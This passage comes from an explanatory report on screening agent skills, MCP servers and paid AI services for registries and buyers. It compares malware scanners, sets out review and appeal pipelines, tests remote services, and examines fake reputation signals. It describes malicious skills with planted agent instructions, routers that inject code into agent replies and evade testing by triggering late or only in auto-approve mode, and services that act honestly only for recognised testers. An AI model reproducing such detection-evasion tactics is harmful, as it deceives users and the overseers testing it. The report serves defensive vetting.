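| Files and static analysis | 28 | 3 |
| Files and trial run | 63 | 5 |
| Files, static analysis and trial run | 68 | 5 |

The trial run made the most difference. Static analysis alone made the models flag too few skills, perhaps because they treated a report with no serious findings as a sign of safety. Combined with the trial run, static analysis helped the models catch five more malicious skills without adding a false alarm.

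Cisco's scanner, running with a small language model, also caught 68 of the 80 but flagged 40 of the 60 harmless skills. This doesn't prove the new design is better, because its main model was about fifteen times larger than the one Cisco's scanner used. The choice of model matters a great deal. Cisco's scanner flagged 23% of the harmless skills in the MalSkills test, 37% in MalSkillBench and 67% here, each time with a different model and a different set of skills. A buyer should ask which model produced the advertised figure.

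The system raised five false alarms among 60 skills, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%. The researchers didn't test skills designed to defeat the system, and they ran each skill only once.

One of the five false alarms was research-lookup, a skill for finding scientific literature. Its documentation includes instructions to download and run a vendor's installation script, and the skill needs an API key. The trial run gave it a risk score of 27.5, below the threshold of 35, and the system described the installation step as harmless in one part of its report. The final verdict was still malware, with a score of 92 out of 100. The installation step carries some risk because the vendor's script could change, but it isn't evidence that the skill's author meant harm.

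### When scanners disagree

Scanners seldom agree, which makes it hard for a registry to avoid such mistakes by running several and acting only when they do. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, a marketplace that indexes skills stored on GitHub. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, or 31%.

| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
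|---|---|
| 1 | 6,032 |
| 2 | 1,629 |
| 3 | 540 |
| 4 | 168 |
| 5 | 33 |

Koc and colleagues found much the same on ClawHub. They compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills: VirusTotal, static analysis, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and 468 were flagged by all three. Each pair of scanners agreed about as often as chance would predict.

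SkillSpector and VirusTotal disagree mainly because they detect different problems. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills that ClawHub labelled suspicious but only 7% of the 206 it labelled malicious. VirusTotal flagged 13% of the suspicious skills and 73% of the malicious ones. A skill that can read all of a user's email may contain no malware, and one that installs a password stealer may request no unusual permissions.

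These figures don't show which scanner is right, because ClawHub's labels come from a language model that sees the scanners' results. A scanner can match a label partly because its own result influenced that label. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, describe the labels as automated decisions rather than established facts.

More context can settle some disagreements. A command that deletes files may look alarming in a skill but make sense in a project for cleaning up disks. Holzbauer and colleagues had a language model check 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged, comparing each skill with the GitHub project around it. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. The check cost about one cent per case.

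That result may be too reassuring. To save money, the model read at most 200 lines of instructions and documentation and 300 lines of code per case. Two people reviewed 18 of the projects and found them all harmless, but that is a small sample. An attacker can also write a convincing project, as happened in the FakeGit campaign. A case that matches its surrounding project well should therefore get lower priority but still be reviewed.

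### Using the scanners in sequence

Simple voting doesn't solve the problem either. Guo and colleagues combined scanners for ordinary software packages with defences against planted instructions. When an alarm from either tool was enough, one pair flagged every skill, malicious or harmless. In another test, they required AI-Infra-Guard or Sentry's scanner to agree with two other tools. Fewer than 2% of harmless skills then triggered an alarm, but the share of malicious skills caught fell to about 36%.

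A better method is to give each scanner a different job. VirusTotal's alarms can go straight to a reviewer, since they are few and often right. AI-Infra-Guard can check everything else, and a trial run can sort its much longer list of alarms.

The table applies this to the 10,000 listings, of which 1% are malicious. The rates for the two scanners come from MalSkillBench, and the calculation treats their errors as independent. The rates for the trial run come from Truong-Le and colleagues' full system, which caught 85% of malicious skills and flagged 8.3% of harmless ones.

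| Step | Malicious listings | Harmless listings |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 9,900 |
| VirusTotal flags, and a person reviews | 22 | 10 |
| AI-Infra-Guard flags among the rest | 68 | 1,533 |
| Still suspicious after a trial run, and a person reviews | 58 | 128 |
| Total for human review | 80 | 138 |

At ten minutes each, reviewing these 218 listings would take about 36 hours. Without the trial run, reviewers would have to check 1,633 listings, which would take about 270 hours. But the trial run also clears 10 malicious listings that a reviewer might have stopped. Another 10 get past both scanners, so about 20 of the 100 malicious listings reach the registry without human review.

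In practice the queue would probably be longer. A harmless skill that one scanner wrongly flags is likely to be flagged by the next, as the installation command in research-lookup shows. A registry with enough staff could use the trial run only to order the queue, and have people work down it as far as time allows.

A registry can respond to different alarms in different ways. It can block a listing that contains known malware, hold one whose trial run revealed something odd, and publish one with broad but accurately disclosed permissions alongside a clear warning.

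### Human review and appeals

In Wang and colleagues' study, two researchers separately examined each of the 620 skills that MalSkills flagged, and a third, more experienced researcher settled disagreements. Many of the 220 skills whose flags they rejected contained installation commands or sent a password to an outside service, which legitimate skills often have to do. To judge an installation command, a reviewer may have to download and examine what it would install.

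Screening software does not always refer a case to a person when it should. Truong-Le and colleagues' system could do so if it had reached no verdict after three rounds of analysis. It never did in the test, although it got 17 of the 140 skills wrong. A registry should therefore set its own rules for which cases go to a person, for instance every listing that handles money and every decision to block a popular service.

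Reviewers also need more than one label. Koc and colleagues describe three ClawHub skills that show why:

- A skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer received SkillSpector's top risk score of 100. ClawHub still judged it clean, because its documentation explained what it did.
- A controller for Roku television devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, received a "suspicious" label. It could accept commands through the messaging service Telegram, which its description didn't make clear.
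- ClawHub labelled a browser tool malicious because its author promoted it as a way to get past websites' checks for bots. It might have done no harm to the person who installed it, so this was a decision about what the marketplace wanted to offer.

Koc and colleagues suggest that reviewers record a skill's stated purpose, its behaviour, its permissions and where it sends data as separate findings before deciding what to do with the listing. They propose human review for disputed cases, but all the labels in their first release are automatic.

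Separate findings also make appeals easier. The Roku controller's author could respond to a note about Telegram by improving the description, but could do little with the word "suspicious" alone. In a fair appeal, the publisher would be told which file and line caused the concern, and someone other than the first reviewer would make the decision. If the publisher changes the code, the new version should go through the whole pipeline again.

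A dishonest publisher could use detailed explanations to learn what the scanners look for. The registry can limit this risk by pointing to the publisher's own text without revealing the rule, and by saying less when it finds known malware. It should also count successful appeals against each rule, and change a rule if most publishers who appeal against it win.

### Measuring what gets through

Appeals reveal false alarms but not malware that a registry accepted by mistake, because nobody appeals an acceptance. Wang and colleagues found 262 of their 400 confirmed cases in ClawHub, Skills.sh and the Skills Directory, all of which advertised security checks. The checks therefore missed some malicious skills, but the miss rate can't be calculated without knowing how many they stopped.

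Checking a random sample of accepted listings won't help much when malicious ones are rare. In the worked example, the two scanners raise no alarm about 8,367 listings, about 10 of which are malicious. A reviewer who checked 200 of them at random would most likely find no malicious ones.

A tester can measure a pipeline's recall directly by submitting harmless imitations of known attacks, with the registry's permission, and counting how many the pipeline rejects. One listing might tell the agent to send an invented password to a server that the tester owns. The reviewers shouldn't know which listings are tests, and the registry should remove any that pass before users can install them. If the pipeline rejects 30 of 40 test listings, its recall for those kinds of attack is probably between 60% and 86%. The tester should also submit some ordinary services, because otherwise a pipeline that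 rejected everything would get a perfect score.

The test covers only the attacks that the tester imitates. It can also understate how much signature services detect, because a harmless imitation won't match any known malware.

### How far the results apply to MCP servers

All the scanner figures above come from skills. The same stages work for an MCP server installed as a package, but in a slightly different order. The registry must first start fx-lite in isolation and save its list of tools to get their descriptions. It can then give the descriptions and the code to the language model together.

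The overall recall figures for skills probably don't apply to MCP servers, because the mix of attacks is different. Code that runs at installation or import turned up among the MCP servers that OX Security flagged, but not among the skills. AI-Infra-Guard, which *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists among the scanners for MCP servers, did much better on skills that used code than on those that used only instructions. It might therefore catch a larger share of malicious servers than of malicious skills, but MalSkillBench didn't test this.

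*VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes an MCP scanner that often raised false alarms because it treated ordinary abilities, such as reading files or starting programs, as evidence of compromise. The paper introduces another scanner that traces whether outside input can reach a dangerous operation, then runs the server to confirm it. This scanner raised no false alarms on the harmless servers in the test. But it looks for accidental security flaws, so it could pass a server deliberately built to steal data.

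Kestrel Rates and other remote services have no package to scan, but the registry can still save their tool descriptions, have a language model read them, and test how the services respond to requests. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports automated tests on 414 MCP servers reachable over the internet, but work to measure how many problems those tests miss or falsely report was still under way.

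## Checking remote services whose code cannot be inspected

Kestrel Rates has passed the identity checks, but its code runs on its own computers, so a reviewer can see only its inputs and outputs.

Kestrel could publish its source code on GitHub, but it would not have to run that code. In The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of OX Security warns that a remote server's code can differ entirely from the code in its public repository. With a package such as fx-lite, a signature at least identifies the code the reviewer read, although *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) notes that the signature does not show what the code does with data.

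A remote service can also respond differently to different callers. Everyone who downloads the same version of fx-lite gets the same file, but Kestrel's operator can see the API key, network address and timing of each request and could make the service behave well only for testers.

Some malicious services attack only under certain conditions, so a short test can miss them. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 428 routers, which are services that pass an agent's requests to AI models and return the replies. Nine routers inserted malicious code into the replies. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes how two of the nine avoided detection. One inserted no malicious code during the first 50 requests, so a reviewer who sent 40 test requests would have passed it. The other attacked only when the agent was running commands without asking for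 approval, and only on projects written in Rust or Go.

### Domain ownership and hosting location

The easiest checks don't require contacting the service. A domain's owner pays for it by the year, and if the registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and receive requests from every agent that still calls it. A reviewer should look up when Kestrel's domain expires and whether its registered owner is still the company that passed the identity checks. The reviewer should do the same for any other domain the service uses, such as one for logins.

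In autumn 2026, OX Security published a survey of how often such problems occur. It covered 15,465 listings, which pointed to 5,095 different hostnames (the names of the machines or services an agent contacts).

| What OX found | Share of hostnames | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| No longer resolved to any address | 2.3% | 117 |
| On expired domains that anyone could register | 0.1% | 6 |
| Hosted outside the United States | 15.6% | 795 |
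| Routed through consumer tunnelling services, probably to personal computers | 0.45% | 23 |

Accounts of the survey differ on how many registries it covered. Infosecurity Magazine names three: the official MCP Registry, GitHub's registry and the marketplace of the coding agent Cline. Bustan's article, published eight days later, gives five but doesn't name them. Both give the same number of listings and hostnames, so they describe the same data. It is safe to say that the survey covered at least the three named registries, and the percentages are the same whichever count is right.

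The six expired domains cost $4 to $12 a year each, so an attacker could have bought them all for at most $72. OX doesn't say how many agents were still calling them. Most hostnames that fail to resolve are less urgent, because someone else may not be able to take them over. Servers also come and go quickly. *Exposed by Design* reports that 193 of 464 confirmed servers were unreachable about three days later. A registry could therefore give an unresponsive server a few days to return, but it should suspend a listing at once if its domain is for sale.

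Hosting outside the United States isn't necessarily a problem. The importer in Lyon may find an American server harder to approve, because European law restricts sending personal data abroad. According to OX's report, MCP has no way to specify a region, so the importer can't use the protocol to require a European server.

Looking up a server's network address gives only a rough idea of where the service runs. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) found that 65 of 76 reachable servers had addresses on the network of Cloudflare, which many websites use as a front for computers elsewhere. Most of the sample came from a single hosting platform, so the share may be lower in general. An address on such a network doesn't show where Kestrel processes or stores data. An operator can also move the service after the check. The importer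 should therefore get the operator to state the location in writing and use the lookup to catch an obviously false answer.

### Comparing declared and observed tools

The reviewer next connects to the server, requests its list of tools and compares the list with the publisher's documentation. Kestrel's documentation describes one tool, which takes two currency codes and a date. If the server also offers a tool for uploading bank statements, or the documented tool also requires a company name, the reviewer should ask why. The documentation may just be out of date. Repeating the request from a second account on a different network can reveal whether the server shows different tools to different callers.

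Many servers don't show their tools without a login. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers, of which 40.55% exposed their tools to anyone. The rest required an API key or a login through OAuth, a common way to give one program access to an account on another. A registry therefore needs an account with most publishers, and if it registers under its own name, each publisher can tell which caller is the tester.

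Sohail suggests a public log to which publishers would submit every version of their tool definitions. A registry could then read the definitions without an account, and a host could check that the server was offering the same ones. Nobody has tested this design.

The login itself also needs checking. Zhou and colleagues found an open server that let anyone search more than 5,000 customer records, including names and phone numbers, because its owner had forgotten to require a login. Most of the other open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations. They also examined the OAuth logins of 119 servers and found at least one flaw in each. Many could leak sensitive information or let an attacker take over a user's account. OAuth flaws matter little for Kestrel, which only needs a key, but they would matter a lot for a service that needed access to the importer's accounting system.

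### Test calls with known answers

For a currency service, the reviewer can request rates for past dates and compare them with a central bank's published figures. Small differences are normal, because providers record rates at different times of day and central banks publish none at weekends. The reviewer therefore has to set a tolerance. A tolerance of 0.5% will catch an error of 2%, but a service that shifts every rate by 0.4% in its own favour will pass. That would misstate the importer's €180,000 of invoices by up to €720. It's better to ask Kestrel which source and time of day it uses, then test against that source with a much smaller tolerance.

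The number of test calls matters too. Suppose Kestrel gives a false rate on 1% of calls, chosen at random. The chance that *n* test calls all miss the false rates is 0.99^*n*, which is about 37% for 100 calls and about 5% for 300.

The same calculation gives the "rule of three". If *n* independent tests find no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean calls, the reviewer can say with the same confidence that Kestrel cheats on less than about 1% of calls like those. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean calls, which would cost $3 at PennyRate's price.

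This assumes the false answers are spread evenly. If Kestrel instead falsified every rate on one random day in a hundred, a reviewer who made all 300 calls on the same day would miss it 99% of the time. Reviewers should therefore spread test calls over many days and cover every currency the importer uses.

Testing is harder when an honest service also makes mistakes. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays (also called routers) that sold access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, to see whether customers got the model they paid for. They chose questions that the real model usually answers correctly and cheaper models often get wrong, asked each question five times, and compared the results with answers from the official service.

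Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different results for at least one model, as did two of the other ten. This doesn't prove that they swapped models, because a relay can also change the answers by altering instructions or settings.

The researchers also simulated relays that swapped models only some of the time. The test flagged only 4% of these relays when a cheaper model from the same family answered a quarter of the questions meant for Astra, and 77.7% when it answered half. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers had chosen the questions using the same cheaper models. When they retested 35 relay-model combinations after 11 to 18 days, seven had gained or lost a flag. Passing or failing a single test is therefore weak evidence about such a service.

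### When the service recognises the tester

The 37% and 5% figures also assume that Kestrel cheats testers as often as it cheats customers. The table gives the chance that a test finds nothing if Kestrel instead recognises some test calls and always answers those honestly, but still cheats on 1% of the rest.

| Test calls | Recognises none | Recognises nine in ten | Recognises all |
|---|---|---|---|
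| 100 | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 100% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 37% | 100% |

Extra calls don't help in the case shown in the last column. Even if the reviewer made a million calls and got the correct rate every time, they would learn only how Kestrel treats reviewers.

A tester is often easy to spot. The account is new, and the requests come from the registry's network, arrive at regular intervals, and cover dates that no real batch of invoices would contain. A tester can disguise some of this by using an ordinary customer account and copying the timing of real work, but can't know which signs the operator looks for. Crosley reports that the router study's researchers acknowledged the same limit, since the routers they tested may have had other triggers that the tests never set off.

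A better method is to check real calls afterwards. The importer's host saves every reply, then compares a random sample with the central bank's rates. Kestrel can't single out the calls that will be checked, because the importer chooses them only after Kestrel has answered. With forty invoices, the importer could check them all, but then it might have no reason to pay Kestrel, since it could use the central bank's rates directly.

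Many services have no free reference to compare with. If an agent buys a credit report on a new supplier, the importer could buy a second report from another provider, but both might rely on the same data. Checking afterwards is also too late if the agent has already acted on the answer. The importer can correct an exchange rate in its accounts, but it may not be able to recover a payment.

Sending less data also helps. Kestrel's tool never receives the amount, so it can't treat a €50 invoice differently from a €50,000 one. A service that received the full invoice, which Halvorsen Bank FX requested, could limit false rates to invoices large enough to make them worthwhile.

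### Marked dummy data

Test calls can show whether a service returns correct answers, but not whether it copies the data it receives. To detect copying, a tester can send dummy data that nobody else has and watch for anyone using it.

Liu, Shou and colleagues sent working credentials for Amazon's cloud service through the 428 routers, and someone later used those sent through 17 of them. The researchers also planted the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and one router drained it. Crosley puts the loss at under $50 and notes that all 18 cases involved free routers. The study included only 28 paid routers, though, so this is weak evidence that paid routers are safer.

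The importer could similarly test a service that reads invoices by sending it an invoice from a made-up supplier, with an email address that appears nowhere else. Any message to that address would show that someone had used the data. Each service should get a different address so that the importer can tell which one the data went through. Any dummy password or key should give access to nothing valuable.

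Even with a separate marker, the importer may not learn who misused the data, because services often pass requests to other services. Crosley describes a request that passes through three routers before it reaches the model's host, while the customer knows only the first. The importer could still drop the service it dealt with, since that service chose the others.

If nothing happens, the importer learns little, because an operator could keep the invoices for a year before using them, or analyse the importer's prices without ever writing to a supplier. The method also needs somewhere to put the marker. Kestrel's tool has no room for one, so the importer's only option would be to register its account with a unique email address.

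### Independent audit

If the operator agrees, an auditor can get information that outside tests can't provide. The auditor can read Kestrel's code, check which version is running, and find out how long it keeps its records. The importer should confirm the report directly with the auditor and check its date and scope. For instance, a report on the security of Kestrel's offices provides almost no evidence about its exchange rates.

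*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors and other third parties sign their findings in a form that software can verify and the signer can later withdraw. An agent could then check for a valid audit before calling a service. But the operator could still change the software after the audit.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation can partly close that gap. It is a signed statement from a processor about the code it loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the general method, which would work like this for Kestrel:

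1. Kestrel runs its program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the processor isolates from everything else, including Kestrel's own operating system.
2. When the program starts, the hardware calculates a measurement. This is a hash, or short fingerprint, of the code and settings it has loaded.
3. The importer's host sends a random number. The processor returns a report that contains the measurement and that number, signed with a key that traces back to the processor's manufacturer.
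4. The host checks that the signature is valid, that the measurement matches an approved program, and that the number is the one it just sent. The last check stops Kestrel from reusing an old report.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out that without attestation, an operator could run a different program and claim it was the approved one. With attestation, an auditor can read the approved program and confirm that it doesn't treat testers differently, and a customer can confirm that the same program is answering. The customer's own host has to make the second check, because otherwise Kestrel could run the approved program for the auditor and another one for everybody else.

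Attestation still leaves a good deal unproved:

- It doesn't show that the program is honest. Somebody has to read the source code and build it to find out what the measurement should be, and *They don't care about this* (2026) notes that most users lack the skill to do this.
- The measurement covers what the processor loaded at the start. If the program later downloads new instructions, its behaviour can change while the measurement stays the same.
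- A genuine program can return false rates if its data source supplies them.
- Data is protected only while it stays inside the isolated area. The encrypted connection therefore has to end there too, as it does in the router design in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), where no other part of the system can read the requests.
- The customer still has to trust the processor and its built-in software.

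For now, few reviewers will be able to use attestation. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a standard address where an MCP server could publish an attestation document, but notes that public MCP servers don't currently publish one. The lack of one is therefore no reason to suspect Kestrel.

### Hidden computation

With some services, the customer can't even see how much work was done. An AI research service, for example, may generate thousands of hidden "thinking" tokens, then return a short answer. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a seller can't price such a service well from the answer alone.

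Suppose the same visible answer can cost the seller anything from *C*min to *C*max, depending on the hidden work, and the seller charges a price *P*. A customer whose request needs little hidden work pays *P*/*C*min times its cost. A customer who deliberately triggers as much hidden work as possible costs the seller *C*max/*P* times what it pays. Multiplying the two gives

(*P*/*C*min) × (*C*max/*P*) = *C*max/*C*min.

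Multiplying the two ratios cancels out the price and leaves *C*max/*C*min, so lowering one ratio always raises the other. If Θ is the largest possible ratio of hidden tokens to visible ones, *C*max/*C*min is at least 1 + Θ. At least one of the two ratios must therefore be √(1 + Θ) or more.

For example, an answer with 100 visible tokens might need anywhere from 0 to 9,900 hidden ones, so Θ is 99. If each token costs the seller a hundredth of a cent, the answer costs the seller between $0.01 and $1. A price of $0.01 is fair to an honest customer but lets a dishonest one get a hundred times what it pays for. A price of $1 protects the seller but charges the honest customer a hundred times the cost. The best compromise is $0.10, which overcharges the honest customer by a factor of ten and undercharges the dishonest one by the same factor.

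The theorem assumes that the price depends only on the visible answer, that hidden tokens cost the seller as much as visible ones, and that the same answer can take very different amounts of hidden work. The customer is also the one who cheats, and the seller bears the loss. The theorem therefore doesn't show that sellers overcharge, or that nobody can ever verify hidden work. It also has little bearing on Kestrel, because looking up a rate takes about the same work every time.

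The gap may be large for AI services. Ling and colleagues estimate that an attacker could multiply costs by 35 to 3,213 across ten models, but these projections rely on published research for the hidden part.

A seller can avoid the dilemma by charging for the hidden tokens, but then the customer has to trust the seller's count. The relay study found a similar problem with input tokens. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six relays, and all six charged exactly the listed price for the tokens they reported. One of the six had reported extra tokens, and a customer could not have discovered this by checking only the arithmetic on its bill.

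The researchers could spot the extra input tokens because they also sent the same requests to the official service. Hidden tokens are harder to check because the amount of thinking can vary even when the answer doesn't. Ling and colleagues suggest that attested hardware could measure the hidden work and sign the resulting price. Until sellers offer that, a customer can choose a fixed price per call, but the seller then has a reason to do less of the hidden work.

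## Using ratings, downloads and payment records as evidence

If a service behaves well only for testers, its customers' experience could reveal what the tests miss. An agent can't interview those customers, but it can see the service's stars, downloads, ratings and payments.

Even when nobody has inflated them, download and payment counts show only that people tried a service and perhaps came back. Customers of a currency service might notice wildly wrong exchange rates, but they couldn't see whether the service kept copies of their data.

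False counts often come from a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. One person might open a thousand accounts and use each to download, rate or pay for an API as if it were a separate customer. The value of a popularity signal therefore depends partly on how much money or effort it takes to fake.

### What each signal costs to fake

The table includes ratings from ERC-8004, a standard for public blockchain registries in which agents have identities and their clients post feedback.

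| Signal | What an honest one would mean | Cost of a false one |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub star | Someone liked or bookmarked the project | $0.10 to $2.00 in July 2024 |
| ClawHub download | Someone fetched the skill | Almost nothing before a fix in March 2026 |
| ERC-8004 rating | A client used the service and judged it | $0.0027 to $0.055 in network fees |
| x402 payment | A customer wanted the service enough to pay | About $0.0026 in network fees, which the payment processor usually covers |

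A false customer's x402 payment goes to the service's own operator, who can use the money again.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched for accounts that starred one project and then went quiet, and for groups that repeatedly starred the same projects together. It found about 6 million suspected fake stars from July 2019 to December 2024. About 90% of the 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns had already disappeared, and many had probably contained malware. Fake stars attracted some real ones for less than two months, but a malware author may need only a few days of attention.

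Download counts can be even easier to fake. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how the security company published an Outlook skill on ClawHub that reported each user's username and domain name. ClawHub limited repeat downloads but left another route to the counter unprotected. Silverfort used it to request more than 20,000 false downloads, and the skill rose to the top of its category. Over the next six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities. An OpenClaw agent looking for an email and calendar skill also chose it, citing its high score. ClawHub fixed the flaw within a day of Silverfort's report. Another researcher told The Stack that he had raised his own skill's count to more than 4,000 in a similar way.

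### Ranking services by who pays them

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, proposed a ranking method called TraceRank, in which a payment counts for more when the payer has standing. It treats x402 payments as a graph, with an arrow from each payer to the service it paid. The method has four steps:

1. Give each wallet or service a starting score, *s*, based on outside evidence such as a trading record or a known owner. Unknown ones get zero.
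2. For each payer *j* and service *i*, add up the payments. Each payment counts as ln(1 + its value in dollars), multiplied by a factor that shrinks with age.
3. Divide this sum by the total for all the service's payers. The result, *w*ⱼᵢ, is the payer's share, and a service's shares add up to 1.
4. Calculate each score, *r*, repeating until the scores settle:

*r*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ + α Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ*r*ⱼ

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the payers' standing passes to the service.

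Suppose PennyRate is honest and an invented rival, QuickRate, pays itself through fake customers. Both services start at zero, every payment is $1 and was made today, and α is 0.5.

| Service | Payer | Payer's score | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PennyRate | An accounting firm | 0.8 | 30 |
| PennyRate | A new wallet | 0 | 10 |
| QuickRate | 1,000 false customers | 0 each | 100,000 |

The firm made three quarters of PennyRate's payments, so PennyRate scores 0.5 × (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0) = 0.3. QuickRate scores 0.5 × 0 = 0, although it has 2,500 times as many payments. Sending the money back to its false customers wouldn't raise QuickRate's score, because it has no standing to pass on to them.

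But the formula averages the payers' scores instead of adding them up. If QuickRate drops its false customers and receives a single $1 payment from a wallet with a score of 0.8, it scores 0.4 and overtakes PennyRate. QuickRate could get that payment by persuading a reputable customer to make one trial call, or by buying an old wallet with good standing.

A rival could also lower PennyRate's score by paying PennyRate. Another 120 one-dollar payments from an unknown wallet would reduce the firm's share to 30 out of 160 and the score to 0.075. The rival wouldn't get the $120 back.

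Shi and Joo left the evaluation of TraceRank to future work.

### How much x402 activity is manufactured

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (July 2026), Ling, Zhou and colleagues identified 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on the Base blockchain from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

Many of the usual signs of fraud don't work here, because genuine agents are also programs that make many small, identical payments. The researchers instead asked whether the money reached anyone outside the group that sent it. They traced where wallets got their money and where services sent their income, then grouped wallets that shared an unusual funder or a telltale address pattern. This let them sort the payments into three classes:

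| Class | What the records show | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and service belong to the same linked group, but some money left it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The payment reached someone outside any group the payer was linked to | 15.02% | 29.09% |

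Three wallets made 27.1 million payments to themselves in a November 2025 campaign. A separate group of 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a service called lnpay, which received $415,765 and returned 98% of it to the wallet that had funded the group.

Some internal payments may be legitimate, since a company that holds wallets for many users might produce similar records. The researchers may also have missed a link that would show some unattributed payments weren't genuine. They could therefore only narrow genuine demand to between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached a service in Coinbase's catalogue, and the upper one is all the money they hadn't shown to be fictitious.

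Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $355,583 in network fees, which the payment processors would cover. The largest sustained fall in activity began on 1 January 2026, the day the biggest processor introduced a per-payment fee. Some of the large groups were also shutting down that month, so the fee may not be the only cause.

Shi and Joo's method would probably do better on this data than a simple count of payments, because groups of new wallets would start at zero and add nothing to a service's score. But it would leave little evidence for ranking honest services. The 25,163 Base listings in Coinbase's catalogue led to only 811 payment addresses, and 249 of those had ever earned $10. An honest service whose few customers were unknown would also score zero.

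### Starting from the buyer's own suppliers

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the services that a buyer already pays, finds other buyers who pay the same services, and looks at what else those buyers pay for. A false customer therefore has no influence until it spends money at a service the buyer uses. The researchers prove that an attacker's rating can't exceed the total it spends this way, however many identities it creates. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't own any of the buyer's existing suppliers and has no honest customers among the other buyers.

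They tested this on 813 buyers who later paid a new service, and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to rank first, or in the top 25, on every buyer's list.

| Ranking method | Put the buyer's next choice first | Cost of first place | Cost of the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Customers who share a supplier with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
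| Ramji and colleagues' best method | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The method predicts about as well as counting customers who share a supplier, but faking first place costs 23 times as much. It gives much less protection to an agent that considers the whole top 25. Reaching first place for only the biggest buyer would cost an attacker $291, which might be worthwhile if that buyer sends valuable data.

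The test also measures what buyers chose, not whether they chose well. The researchers removed payments that wallets made to themselves, but other manufactured payments may remain. They did this work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used in most x402 payments.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the damage when reputation is wrong. Participants extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the payer to the seller. Attackers can create any amount of trust among their own identities, but that doesn't increase how much trust honest participants have extended to them. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the money at risk stayed within the limit. Approving a typical payment costs $0.04 to $0.21, far too much for a lookup priced at a tenth of a cent.

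### Ratings on ERC-8004

ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum in January 2026. By 3 August, its registries held 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 blockchains, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the ratings, while Base had about 10% of the identities and 79% of the ratings.

Many agent identities registered on blockchains may not belong to working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) reports that, in data up to 13 May, only 3% of identities on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

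The ratings were even less reliable:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

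The researchers flagged reviewers whose wallets were first funded by the same source. A shared source is suspicious but not proof, since unrelated people can use the same wallet provider.

An agent's owner can't rate it directly but can rate it from a new wallet. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and reviewers can enter almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Even if ratings had to be between 0 and 100, one perfect rating would raise the typical agent's average to 90.

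Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, and a limit on the influence of reviewers who share a funder. They also want each rating tied to a payment or a completed task. Proof of payment would help less than it seems, because QuickRate's false customers could pay QuickRate, get the money back and attach a genuine receipt to their ratings. The registry would also have to check that the reviewer and the service were independent of each other.

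The same problem could also affect TraceRank, since Shi and Joo suggest ERC-8004 records as one source of starting scores. An attacker could then buy reputation for a few cents.

### Newcomers and hidden harms

Reputation also favours established services. Shi and Joo multiply a service's reputation by its relevance to the search, so a new service with unknown customers scores zero however well it fits. Ramji and colleagues' method can't rate a new service until a buyer who shares a supplier with the searcher has paid it. Established services then get more work and more evidence in their favour. Similarly, He and colleagues found that a 1% rise in real GitHub stars one month was associated with a 0.36% rise the next.

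A registry could reserve one place on each shortlist for a newcomer that has passed every check, and agents could try it on tasks without sensitive data. Attackers can always pose as newcomers, so the registry shouldn't relax its checks for that place.

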